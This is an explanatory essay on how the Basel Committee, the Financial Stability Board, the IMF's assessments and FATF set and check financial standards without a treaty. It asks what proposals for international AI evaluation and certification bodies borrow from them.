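# The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board as models for international AI evaluation standards

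## How the Basel Committee sets bank rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that has set international standards for banks since 1974. It has no founding treaty and its standards are not legally binding, yet nearly every country with internationally active banks has written at least some of them into its own rules. Several people who want governments to oversee advanced AI have borrowed from the Committee or related bodies in their proposals. These proposals raise the question of whether governments could agree on standards for evaluating AI systems as they did for banks.

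A supervisor is a national authority with legal power to inspect firms, demand information and order changes. The Federal Reserve, for example, is one of several supervisors of American banks. A jurisdiction is a country, or a bloc such as the EU, that makes and enforces its own rules. Soft law means agreed international standards that become legally binding only when a jurisdiction puts them into its own rules. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether users can talk it out of a refusal.

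### A bank failure in Cologne

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. They closed it at the end of the German banking day, after some of its trading partners had paid it Deutsche marks but before they had received the dollars they were owed in New York, and those dollars did not arrive. A national authority's decision about one of its own banks had caused losses at banks supervised by other authorities. Franklin National Bank of New York failed later the same year. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) main industrial economies set up the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975.

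The Basel Committee began by deciding who supervises what, and turned to capital rules later. Its 1975 paper, which became known as the Concordat, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between the home and host countries' supervisors so that no foreign office would escape supervision. The Committee has since grown from the G10 to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to its own history. Eight observers also attend, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF.

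The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force." The Committee relies on its members' commitments to put the standards into effect at home by an agreed date, to let the Committee review their rules and practice, and to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests" when they take part in its work. Each member sends a senior official who has authority to commit the institution, but not the country's parliament. The secretariat sits at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, and most of its professional staff are on temporary loan from member authorities, so the people who draft the standards come largely from the offices that will have to apply them.

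### From working group to bank

First, experts from the member authorities do the technical work on a standard in working groups. Senior staff in a smaller number of permanent groups guide these experts and report to the Committee, which usually meets three times a year. The Committee then publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone. The charter requires this consultation for standards. It normally lasts 90 calendar days, or 45 for a technical amendment, and the Committee generally publishes each comment unless its author asks for confidentiality.

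After revising the draft, the members decide by consensus. There is no weighted vote by which a majority could override an unwilling member, so objections have to be overcome through argument, concessions or outside pressure. Major decisions also go to an oversight body of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. The Committee continues to revise its rules after adopting them. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to its framework for global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, and opened a consultation on the method for identifying them. The amendments address "window dressing," in which a bank trims its balance sheet around the reporting date to look smaller than it usually is.

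The standard has no legal force of its own, so banks have no new obligation until their jurisdiction adopts it. Under the charter, each jurisdiction is expected to do this through its own rule-making process by the agreed date. If it cannot copy the text, it should seek the closest equivalent, and it may always be stricter, since the standards are minimums. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies publish a proposed rule and take comments again. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes the standard into its rulebook. The EU adopts it through legislation. Once the domestic rule is in force, the bank does the calculation and reports the result to its supervisor, who can now order it to raise more capital or stop paying dividends.

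### The 1988 accord and its successors

The best-known standard produced this way is a minimum capital ratio for banks. A bank's capital is the money that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors suffer, mostly shareholders' investments and retained profits. The capital ratio is this capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. The 1988 Basel accord required a ratio of at least 8% by the end of 1992.

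A hypothetical bank has three kinds of assets, measured in millions of any currency. The accord treated loans to the governments of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, as risk-free.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| OECD government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 |

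Eight percent of 150 is 12, so the bank needs 12 of capital. Lending another 100 to companies would require 8 more, another 100 in mortgages would require 4, and another 100 in government bonds would require none. The rule was simple enough for a supervisor in Tokyo to check and one in Frankfurt to compare, which was much of its appeal. But it was also crude, because a loan to a failing manufacturer carried the same weight as a loan to a solid one.

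Basel II, which the Committee published in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, tied the weights more closely to risk. It let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans if their supervisor approved. It also added wider public disclosure and a supervisor's review of each bank's own capital assessment. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too little ready cash. Basel III, first issued in December 2010, called for more and better capital, enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and extra capital at the largest banks.

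It also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. If the bank in the example swaps its company loans for government bonds, its risk-weighted assets drop to 50 and the 8% rule requires only 4 of capital against total assets of 300. A leverage ratio of 3%, the Basel III minimum, still requires 9. The last part of the package, agreed in 2017, added an "output floor" that limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Modeled risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives 150 and the bank's models give 90, the bank must use about 109.

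### Why states adopted a rule nobody could enforce

The Basel Committee's published history gives an accurate but incomplete account of the 1988 accord's origins, attributing it to worry over the Latin American debt crisis and to a "broad consensus" on weighing risk.

By 1983 large American banks held loans that several Latin American governments could not repay. Congress passed a law that put more money into the International Monetary Fund and required bank regulators to set minimum capital levels and press other countries to strengthen theirs. American bankers complained that Japanese rivals, which held far less capital against each loan, would undercut them. In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a common approach in Basel. The talks stalled because members could not agree on what counted as capital or how much a bank should hold, and governments whose banks did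 well under the existing arrangement had no reason to hurry.

After nearly three years of discussion among all the Committee's members had produced no agreed text, the American authorities turned to the British. In January 1987 the two announced a bilateral agreement on one definition of capital and one set of risk weights. This put pressure on the other members, because foreign banks might have to meet the same standard to do business in New York or London, and no large international bank could give up both markets. Japan joined the talks within months. The Committee published its own draft in December 1987, eleven months after the bilateral deal, and the G10 governors approved the accord in July 1988.

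Scholars disagree about why states complied with the Basel rules without a treaty. Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), began from a problem every supervisor faces. Requiring banks to hold more capital makes the banking system safer but loses business to foreign banks under looser rules. A common standard makes the system safer without that loss, so on this view states complied because they wanted its benefits. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in *A New World Order* (2004), added that officials who meet regularly in networks of regulators exchange information, come to trust one another and care about their standing among their peers, so their promises can hold without a court to enforce them. Kapstein also gave power a role, arguing that the American and British authorities did much to bring other countries along.

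Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors explained the accord in terms of power. In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), they argued that American politicians, facing voters angry about bank rescues and bankers angry about the cost of new capital rules, shifted part of that cost onto foreign competitors, above all the Japanese. In their account, other governments were better off joining the accord than being excluded from the two main financial centers, but no better off than if there had been no accord. Beth Simmons argued more generally in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that the dominant financial center picks the rule that suits it, and others follow because markets reward them or the center pressures them. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a lawyer, used the argument against Slaughter's account of networks in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argued that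 because regulators answer to governments and voters at home, a network without powers of its own will struggle whenever a standard creates losers or gives members a reason to cheat.

The timing of 1987 is strong evidence for the power account. The shared interest in sound banks already existed in 1984, but it did not produce an agreement until exclusion became a possibility. Still, Japan does not seem to have simply borne the costs. The final accord let banks count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares toward the second tier of capital, which was very valuable to Japanese banks with large shareholdings. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), a study of share prices, found that investors in Japanese banks gained during the negotiations. Japan was the target, but the consensus procedure in Basel left it room to bargain, whatever Washington intended.

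Shared interest better explains what happened after the accord. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10's banks with material international business met the minimum, and countries outside the Committee adopted the ratio as well. Some of that was surely market pressure, since a bank that could not report a Basel ratio looked suspect to foreign lenders, as Simmons argues. Still, nobody had threatened most of these countries. Market power probably secured the first agreement, while a shared need for a common measure, along with habit and professional contact, has probably done more to keep the system going. If so, a group hoping to copy Basel for AI cannot assume that expert meetings alone would have produced the accord.

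### Where the final package stands in late 2026

The 2017 reforms are another test of the two accounts, because this time the United States moved slowly. The agreed starting date was 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. As of 30 September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules adopting the full final package and 47% had finished putting it into effect, according to the Basel Committee's count, which omits Russia.

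American regulators made their first attempt in July 2023, with a plan they estimated would raise capital requirements at the affected banks by 16%. A 2024 revision reduced the projected increase for the largest banks to 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Neither became law. On 19 March 2026 the agencies started over with what the law firm Simpson Thacher called a second full attempt in *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). This version would lower requirements by about 5%, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

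The American text also departs from the standard in substance. *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) notes that it drops the output floor. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) reports that it also abolishes banks' own models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud, system failures and the like). A floor under modeled figures has much less effect once most of the models are gone. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would run a single standardized calculation instead of the two they now run side by side, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The charter's phrase about equivalent outcomes leaves open whether these changes comply with Basel III.

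Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had already postponed its new rules to January 2026. In January 2025 it postponed them by another year to let "greater clarity" emerge about American plans, as quoted in MNI's *BOE* (2025). The regulator's *PS1/26* (2026) sets out the final rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, except that those on banks' own models for market risk (the risk of losses on traded assets) start in 2028. The regulator also made its own adjustments, including one that offsets the new rules' effect on loans to small businesses and infrastructure projects so that overall requirements for such lending do not rise.

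The EU applied everything except the market-risk rules on 1 January 2025. It postponed those twice, to 2026 and then to 2027, because other jurisdictions were making no progress, as the Council of the EU explained. That used up the delays its law allowed. In June 2026 Brussels found another way: the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced a multiplier that would cancel out the capital increase for affected banks for three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. By then the Commission was already planning permanent changes to keep level with the United States, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. (FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the formal name of the market-risk standard.)

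The delays in London and Brussels fit the power account rather well, since both gave competition as a reason and London named the American plans. The pattern across the different standards fits it less neatly. By September 2026 the new rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor were in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions, none of which had waited for the Americans to finish. For market risk the figure was a little over 40%. The most likely explanation is that a trading desk in Paris competes with American banks every day, while a mortgage lender in Lyon has few American rivals. The Prudential Regulation Authority said it wanted to move in step with other jurisdictions on market risk because trading crosses borders. Members have followed soft law most closely where moving first does little to put their banks at a disadvantage. With few exceptions, they have now told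 their banks to apply the whole package by April 2027. The American proposal of March 2026 set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

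## How countries check one another's bank supervision

Officials from other countries will judge whether the new American rules still count as Basel III, and the Basel Committee plans to publish their findings in the second quarter of 2029. Their review is part of the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), one of three arrangements through which countries check one another's bank rules and supervision. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial authorities and standard setters, organizes peer reviews, in which officials from several jurisdictions examine another's rules or practice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines whole financial systems through its Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP).

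A country can copy a Basel standard into its rules word for word and still have supervisors who never examine a bank's files. The Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) assesses the written rules, while the IMF and World Bank's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) is the main check on how supervisors apply them.

### Reading the rulebook

Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the jurisdiction under review first assesses itself. Experts from other members' authorities, two to each topic, then go through the standard line by line and list the places where the domestic rule is weaker. They estimate how each gap affects the ratios reported by a sample of banks, which normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all banks under the standard. A rule that is stricter than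 Basel does not offset a gap elsewhere. The review takes about a year.

The team proposes a grade for each component of the standard and one overall. "Compliant" means that any gaps have no effect on financial stability or fair competition between countries' banks. The effect is limited for "largely compliant," significant for "partially non-compliant" and severe for "non-compliant." Until 2025 the Committee called the third grade "materially non-compliant." It said it changed the name for clarity, though the new one also sounds milder. The overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the lowest component grade.

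The full Committee approves the report. The jurisdiction under review can comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision, and if members still disagree, the minority's views go in a footnote. This means a member can hold up a new standard but cannot veto its own grade. The Committee publishes the report with the jurisdiction's reply. The handbook sets no fine or suspension for a bad grade. A jurisdiction that amends its rules can ask for a better grade, and one that doesn't amend them does not have to report back until a later review.

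The Committee times its reviews to its standards, so they do not happen at fixed intervals. The Committee assessed capital rules between 2012 and 2016, then two liquidity rules and a limit on large exposures to single borrowers. The current round, on the leverage ratio and risk-weighted assets, began in 2025. The American and EU capital grades date from December 2014 and will be more than fourteen years old when the next ones are issued. The handbook contains one penalty for delay. A jurisdiction that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will temporarily be listed as "non-compliant" on the Committee's website.

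The assessors grade a country's written rules, not whether banks obey them or supervisors enforce them. *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) reports that the Committee graded Britain's rules "largely compliant" on two standards in December 2025.

### Peer reviews at the FSB

G20 leaders set up the FSB at their London summit in April 2009, replacing a smaller forum that had done little to prevent the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries as well as central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with the IMF, the World Bank and standard setters such as the Basel Committee. The FSB has been an association under Swiss law since 2013. Its charter, like the Basel Committee's, creates no legal obligations.

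Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) nonetheless promise when they join to put international financial standards into effect and to undergo peer reviews, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as "an obligation of membership." In 2010 they also agreed to have an assessment under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) every five years and to publish how far they meet the main standards. An FSB country review was designed to come two or three years after an FSAP. In it, officials from other members look at what the country has done about some of the IMF's main recommendations.

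A thematic review compares all the members on one subject. The FSB published one in October 2026 on public funding for winding up failed banks. Its plans for the year, summarized in JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme*, included more reviews of both types. In both, the reviewers draft a report with recommendations but no grades, the members discuss it, and the FSB publishes it. A government that ignores the recommendations faces awkward questions from its peers and perhaps bad press.

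### The IMF's examinations and the treaty behind them

The Basel Committee and the FSB operate without a treaty, but the IMF has had one since 1944, the Articles of Agreement. Article IV requires members to let the Fund monitor their economic policies and to consult with it, usually every year.

The IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a voluntary program. In September 2010 the IMF's Executive Board made the program's stability assessments a mandatory part of Article IV monitoring for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors, meaning those whose troubles could spread widely. The Board raised the number to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in its 2021 review. Thirty-two of these jurisdictions must have an assessment every five years, and the other 15 every ten years.

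The mandatory assessment covers only the main risks to stability, the authorities' framework for dealing with them and their ability to manage a crisis. A detailed, graded examination of bank supervision remains voluntary, and the IMF needs the country's consent to publish. In *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Board and not to management, found that mandatory assessments of a list of countries fixed in advance left too few resources for other countries, some of them more vulnerable.

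In an FSAP, IMF staff and outside experts, joined by World Bank staff in developing economies, interview supervisors and bankers and run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a recession or a market crash. They examine supervision in detail using the Basel Committee's *Core Principles*, a list of what good supervision requires, such as independence, legal powers, enough skilled staff and a willingness to act early. They grade the country's compliance with each principle on a four-step scale like the RCAP's, but give no overall grade.

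| | RCAP | FSB peer review | FSAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Officials from other Basel Committee members | Officials from other FSB members | IMF staff and outside experts, with the World Bank in developing economies |
| Against what | The text of a Basel standard | Earlier FSAP advice or agreed reforms | The *Core Principles* and the staff's own analysis of risk |
| How often | Once per standard | Country reviews after an FSAP; thematic reviews as needed | Every five or ten years for 47 jurisdictions, by request elsewhere |
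| Grade | Overall and for each component | None | For each principle, if the country agrees to a detailed examination |
| Published | Yes, with the jurisdiction's reply | Yes | Usually, with the country's consent |
| After a bad result | Follow-up and a chance of a better grade | Recommendations and peer pressure | Recommendations, which the IMF can raise at its regular consultations |

### The United States under review

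The United States had its first FSAP in 2010, eleven years after the program began. The IMF's staff welcomed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, but regretted that Congress had left the country's fragmented system of regulators largely in place. The FSB's country review followed in August 2013 and covered three subjects from the FSAP: oversight of risks to the whole financial system, supervision of clearing and payment systems, and insurance. The reviewers credited the United States with creating a council of regulators to watch for systemic risk, but asked the council to take a more systematic approach. They also wanted more uniform insurance rules across the states.

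The RCAP review of American capital rules ran through most of 2014. Mark Branson, the head of Switzerland's financial supervisor, led seven experts from China, Japan, Britain, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the European Commission. They visited twice and met American regulators and two of the largest banks. They graded the rules "largely compliant" overall. They graded seven of the 13 components "compliant," four "largely compliant" and two "materially non-compliant," according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* (2014).

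One of the two low grades concerned securitizations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The Basel standard used credit rating agencies' ratings to set the capital for each slice, but the Dodd-Frank Act had banned such ratings from American bank rules. American regulators replied that their substitute required more capital on average, and that the Committee was moving toward a similar method. The other low grade concerned market risk, where the regulators had kept a temporary provision after it expired. They said they were waiting for the Committee to finish rewriting its own rules.

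During the Basel Committee's review of American bank regulation, the American agencies proposed amendments to their rules on banks' internal credit models. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) reports that the Committee extended the cut-off date to take the amendments into account, and acknowledges that the grade for this component would otherwise have been worse. Counting the amendments was fairly generous, since they were only a proposal; the current handbook requires final rules.

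The assessors did not evaluate how effective American supervision was and referred readers to the IMF, which was due to examine it in 2015. The IMF's review, under its Financial Sector Assessment Program, found that the banking system had become stronger and that risks were moving toward asset managers, insurers and other nonbanks. The IMF conducted another review under the program in 2020.

### Europe's low grade

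The EU received its capital grade on the same day as the United States, and the EU's was lower. The Committee found the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, although 12 of its 14 components were "compliant" or "largely compliant." The Committee had graded Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada "compliant" (World Economic Forum, *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules*, 2014).

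The EU got the lowest grade on one component because it had exempted certain derivatives from a Basel III rule. The rule requires banks to hold capital against the risk that derivatives lose value because the other party's finances weaken. The assessors also objected to how European banks using their own models could treat loans to governments and companies, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014). One problem with the treatment of company loans was a discount on the capital required for lending to small businesses.

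The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) defended the discount as a deliberate choice by European lawmakers, who wanted to protect growth and jobs. It also argued that some of the assessors' methods may have exaggerated the gaps, and that the EU applied rules written for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. It said only that the findings "may be taken into account" in future reviews of the law.

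In 2019 the EU extended the small-business discount to larger loans and added one for infrastructure. While lawmakers were debating the law to put the final part of Basel III into effect, the heads of the European Banking Authority and of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, with the central bank's vice-president, warned that further departures could bring the EU down to the lowest overall grade. They cited harm to Europe's reputation and higher funding costs for its banks (Campa, de Guindos and Enria, 2022, *Strong rules, strong banks*). The 2014 grade had given them an argument to use at home, but the final law kept both discounts and the derivatives exemption.

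The EU's departures from the Basel standards have not left its banks thinly capitalized. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, in *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*, found that EU requirements were largely in line with Basel, though some important elements were softer. They also calculated that under the American rules in force at the end of 2025, the EU's largest banks would need more capital and its mid-sized banks would need less.

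### Do the reviews change rules?

Many jurisdictions amended their rules because of RCAP reviews, and the Basel Committee has credited the first round on capital with around a thousand amendments. Jurisdictions made a large share of these before they were graded, since they have months to correct their rules between the self-assessment and the cut-off date. The seven "compliant" grades given outside the EU and the United States by 2014 partly reflect these corrections.

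However, the count gives a missing definition the same weight as a missing capital charge, and regulators might have made some of the changes anyway. The reviews seem to work best on omissions that nobody at home wants to defend. They have done much less about exceptions that a legislature deliberately chose, such as the American ban on credit ratings or the European small-business discount. In both cases the Committee moved its standard somewhat closer to the exception. It added a securitization method close to the American one, and in 2017 it lowered the standard risk weight on loans to smaller companies from 100% to 85%. Some of this is healthy, because a review can expose a bad standard as well as a bad rule, but a small member could hardly count on the Committee to adjust a standard in its favor.

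The FSB has been studying the same problem. In 2025 the G20 asked it to review fifteen years of monitoring, and it chose Randal Quarles, its former chair, to lead the work (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Preliminary findings released that October showed that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent" implementation despite active monitoring, according to Finadium's *FSB’s Bailey warns on incomplete reforms*. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's foreword to the FSB Annual Report 2025* (2026) reported that implementation had slowed and said the next phase would look for the causes. Monitoring may still have helped, since nobody knows how far members would have drifted without it, but the findings suggest that publishing more progress reports will not be enough.

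### What the assessors missed

The biggest gap before 2008 was the lack of any FSAP for the United States, where the crisis began. Participation was voluntary, and the United States had not taken part. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Independent Evaluation Office, put only part of the blame on this gap. It found that IMF staff had admired American finance and even held it up as a model for other countries, and it cited groupthink and a reluctance to challenge powerful members. An earlier FSAP might therefore have been favorable. The IMF's management broadly accepted the findings and pointed to changes already under way, including the mandatory assessments of 2010.

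Ireland volunteered for an FSAP, and in 2006 an IMF team updated it and judged the outlook for the financial system to be positive. Two years later the government guaranteed the debts of its main banks, which had lent far too much against property, and the rescue eventually cost the state about €64 billion. The assessors had identified rising household debt and the housing boom as risks, but their stress tests indicated that the banks could cope, and that finding had more influence. Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, investigated the failure in *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010). He mainly blamed the banks and the domestic supervisors who were too deferential to them, and he noted the reassuring tone of the IMF's assessment. The outside check probably made matters worse by giving complacent officials an expert opinion to rely on.

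Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 exposed a different weakness, which is that governments decide how far to extend Basel III's 30-day liquidity standard beyond the internationally active banks it was written for. Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. The Federal Reserve's changes the next year left Silicon Valley Bank, which grew to about $210 billion in assets, outside the liquidity requirement. In an official review published in April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

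Those figures suggest the exemption did harm, though the requirement might not have saved the bank. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and were about to take out another $100 billion, a faster run than any 30-day rule assumes. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had seen problems but not forced the bank to fix them. He also blamed the looser rules and lighter supervision after 2018. Quarles, who held Barr's job when the Federal Reserve made those changes, has denied that they contributed to the failure.

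The Basel Committee's October 2023 report on the turmoil also placed responsibility first with banks' managers and stressed early action by supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. An RCAP review would probably not have caught the exemption or the weak supervision, because the program covers rules for internationally active banks and leaves supervision to the FSAP. In July 2023, four months after the failure, the Committee published its assessment of another American liquidity rule, which had not applied to the bank either.

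## What AI governance proposals borrow from finance

The two most detailed proposals for an international AI regulator that draw on finance both cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and neither takes the Basel Committee or the FSB as a model. The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it publicly lists jurisdictions that fall short. A country on a FATF list can lose foreign capital, whereas a low grade from the Basel Committee carries no penalty. Other writers on AI have looked to the FSB or to bank regulation more generally.

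### An organization for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments might need. A scientific commission would seek expert agreement on AI's risks and benefits, a research project would work on safety, and a public-private partnership would widen access to the technology. The fourth, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards for the most capable systems. The paper, some of whose eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compares this organization to FATF, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It does not mention the Basel Committee or the FSB.

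The organization would have two objectives. The first is to spread regulation and make it more uniform. Governments could adopt a ready-made standard instead of working out their own safety rules for AI developers, and the organization would help those that lack the capacity to apply it. Developers would also face fewer conflicting rules abroad. The second is to monitor compliance, which may be necessary where governments are tempted to undercut one another's rules. Kapstein described the same temptation in bank regulation.

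In the lightest form of monitoring, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. FATF, ICAO and the IMO go further and examine whether a country has adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would look for large data centers and visit them, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

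They conceded several other difficulties. International standards usually take a long time to write, and AI changes quickly. A small group of countries could move faster, but might then struggle to bring in the rest. Governments would need a reason to join, such as access to AI technology or computing power, or the threat that members would refuse their AI exports. Deciding which systems to cover would also be difficult, because billions of people already use AI and models that led the field a year ago are widely available. They were mostly laying out options, and concluded only that such a body "may be valuable" if the risks are global and countries cannot protect themselves by technical means alone.

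### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws on the stricter of those options. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would practice jurisdictional certification, which means approving a country's regulatory system rather than a firm or product. The proposal is modeled on ICAO, the IMO and FATF, and it also leaves out the Basel Committee and the FSB. Three people worked on both this paper and the earlier one, so the two are not independent support for the FATF model. The plan covers only civilian AI because Trager, Harack and colleagues expected military agreements to take much longer.

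The plan begins with national regulators, which would issue separate licenses for developing and releasing models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, for the firms that train them, and for large data centers. Before building a model above that threshold, a firm would describe the project to its regulator, and the firm or an outside tester would evaluate the risks. AI evaluation would take place within each country, as bank inspection does.

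Next, the IAIO would agree minimum standards with these regulators and check that each jurisdiction's law contains them and its authorities can enforce them. These reviews would be broader than the Basel Committee's, which cover only the written rules. A country without the staff to oversee its own AI firms could ask the IAIO to monitor them, but would still impose any penalties itself.

Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialized chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that does not. According to Trager, Kreps and Harack in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a few major countries could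 start the scheme and let trade pressure bring in others. The American and British authorities used market power in a similar way in 1987.

Trade restrictions also hurt the country imposing them. If an uncertified country sold cheap AI software, each member would want the others to stop buying it but would be tempted to keep buying it itself. Under most agreements, punishing these free-riders would then require political will. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying the software would risk losing its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to organize to prevent it.

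The paper acknowledges that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one key market could lead others to leave. The IAIO would still have to withdraw a certificate from a member that cheated, which would be much harder with a large economy than with a small one.

Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of firms to domestic regulators, mainly to protect secrets. A thorough check of an advanced model may require access to its inner workings and details of how it was trained. International inspectors who collected this knowledge from every leading company could leak it, and spies would have good reason to target them. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which some states are believed to have used to learn technological secrets. Under their proposed "firewall," an American regulator would see an American firm's secrets, while the IAIO would assess the regulator's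 work. This would not stop every leak, since the people writing the standards would also need to know something about the most advanced methods.

According to the paper, the IAIO would need no powers granted by treaty. It would publish standards and issue certificates, while members would impose penalties through their own trade laws. It could even be a private non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. The paper could also have cited the Basel Committee, which sets standards without a treaty. Existing treaties would still matter, because members of the World Trade Organization may have to show that a trade restriction is necessary and that no milder measure would do. The paper says the restrictions would probably pass this test if they actually reduced the risks.

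### What FATF's lists achieve

FATF had 39 members in 2022, but more than 200 jurisdictions had committed to its 40 recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies that use the same methods. FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which experts from several governments examine another country. They give one set of ratings for whether the country's laws and institutions meet each recommendation and another for effectiveness, meaning how far the country achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as preventing criminals from hiding behind shell companies.

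A country may face further review if it falls short on 20 or more of FATF's 40 recommendations, on three or more of the six that FATF regards as essential, or on most of the practical outcomes. FATF's members can also nominate a country for review because of a specific threat. A country that agrees to fix its weaknesses under an action plan may go on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring." The black list is for high-risk countries that are not cooperating. FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra care with these countries and, in some cases, to apply countermeasures. In February 2021, Iran and North Korea were on the black list and 19 jurisdictions, including Pakistan, Panama and the Cayman Islands, were on the grey list.

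Trager and colleagues cite a rise in compliance with FATF's recommendations, from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, as evidence that such a system can work. They add in a footnote that FATF's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. The FATF (2022) report behind these figures, which covers 120 jurisdictions, also contains much lower scores for effectiveness.

| Jurisdictions assessed | Satisfactory laws and rules | Satisfactory effectiveness |
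|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The gap between law and practice is especially wide for shell companies. About half of the jurisdictions had adequate laws on who owns and controls a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks within a year of the evaluators' visit, which suggests that some did so more to prepare for the evaluation than to fight money laundering.

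The comparison is a little unfair to the countries, because FATF updated the ratings for laws when a country made improvements after its evaluation but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. Some countries had probably become more effective since then, but updating their ratings would be unlikely to close a gap of 55 percentage points. The 76% is good evidence that evaluation and the threat of listing can get laws passed, but weak evidence that they get those laws enforced. The IAIO would face the same problem, although its designers wanted it to judge enforcement and possibly results.

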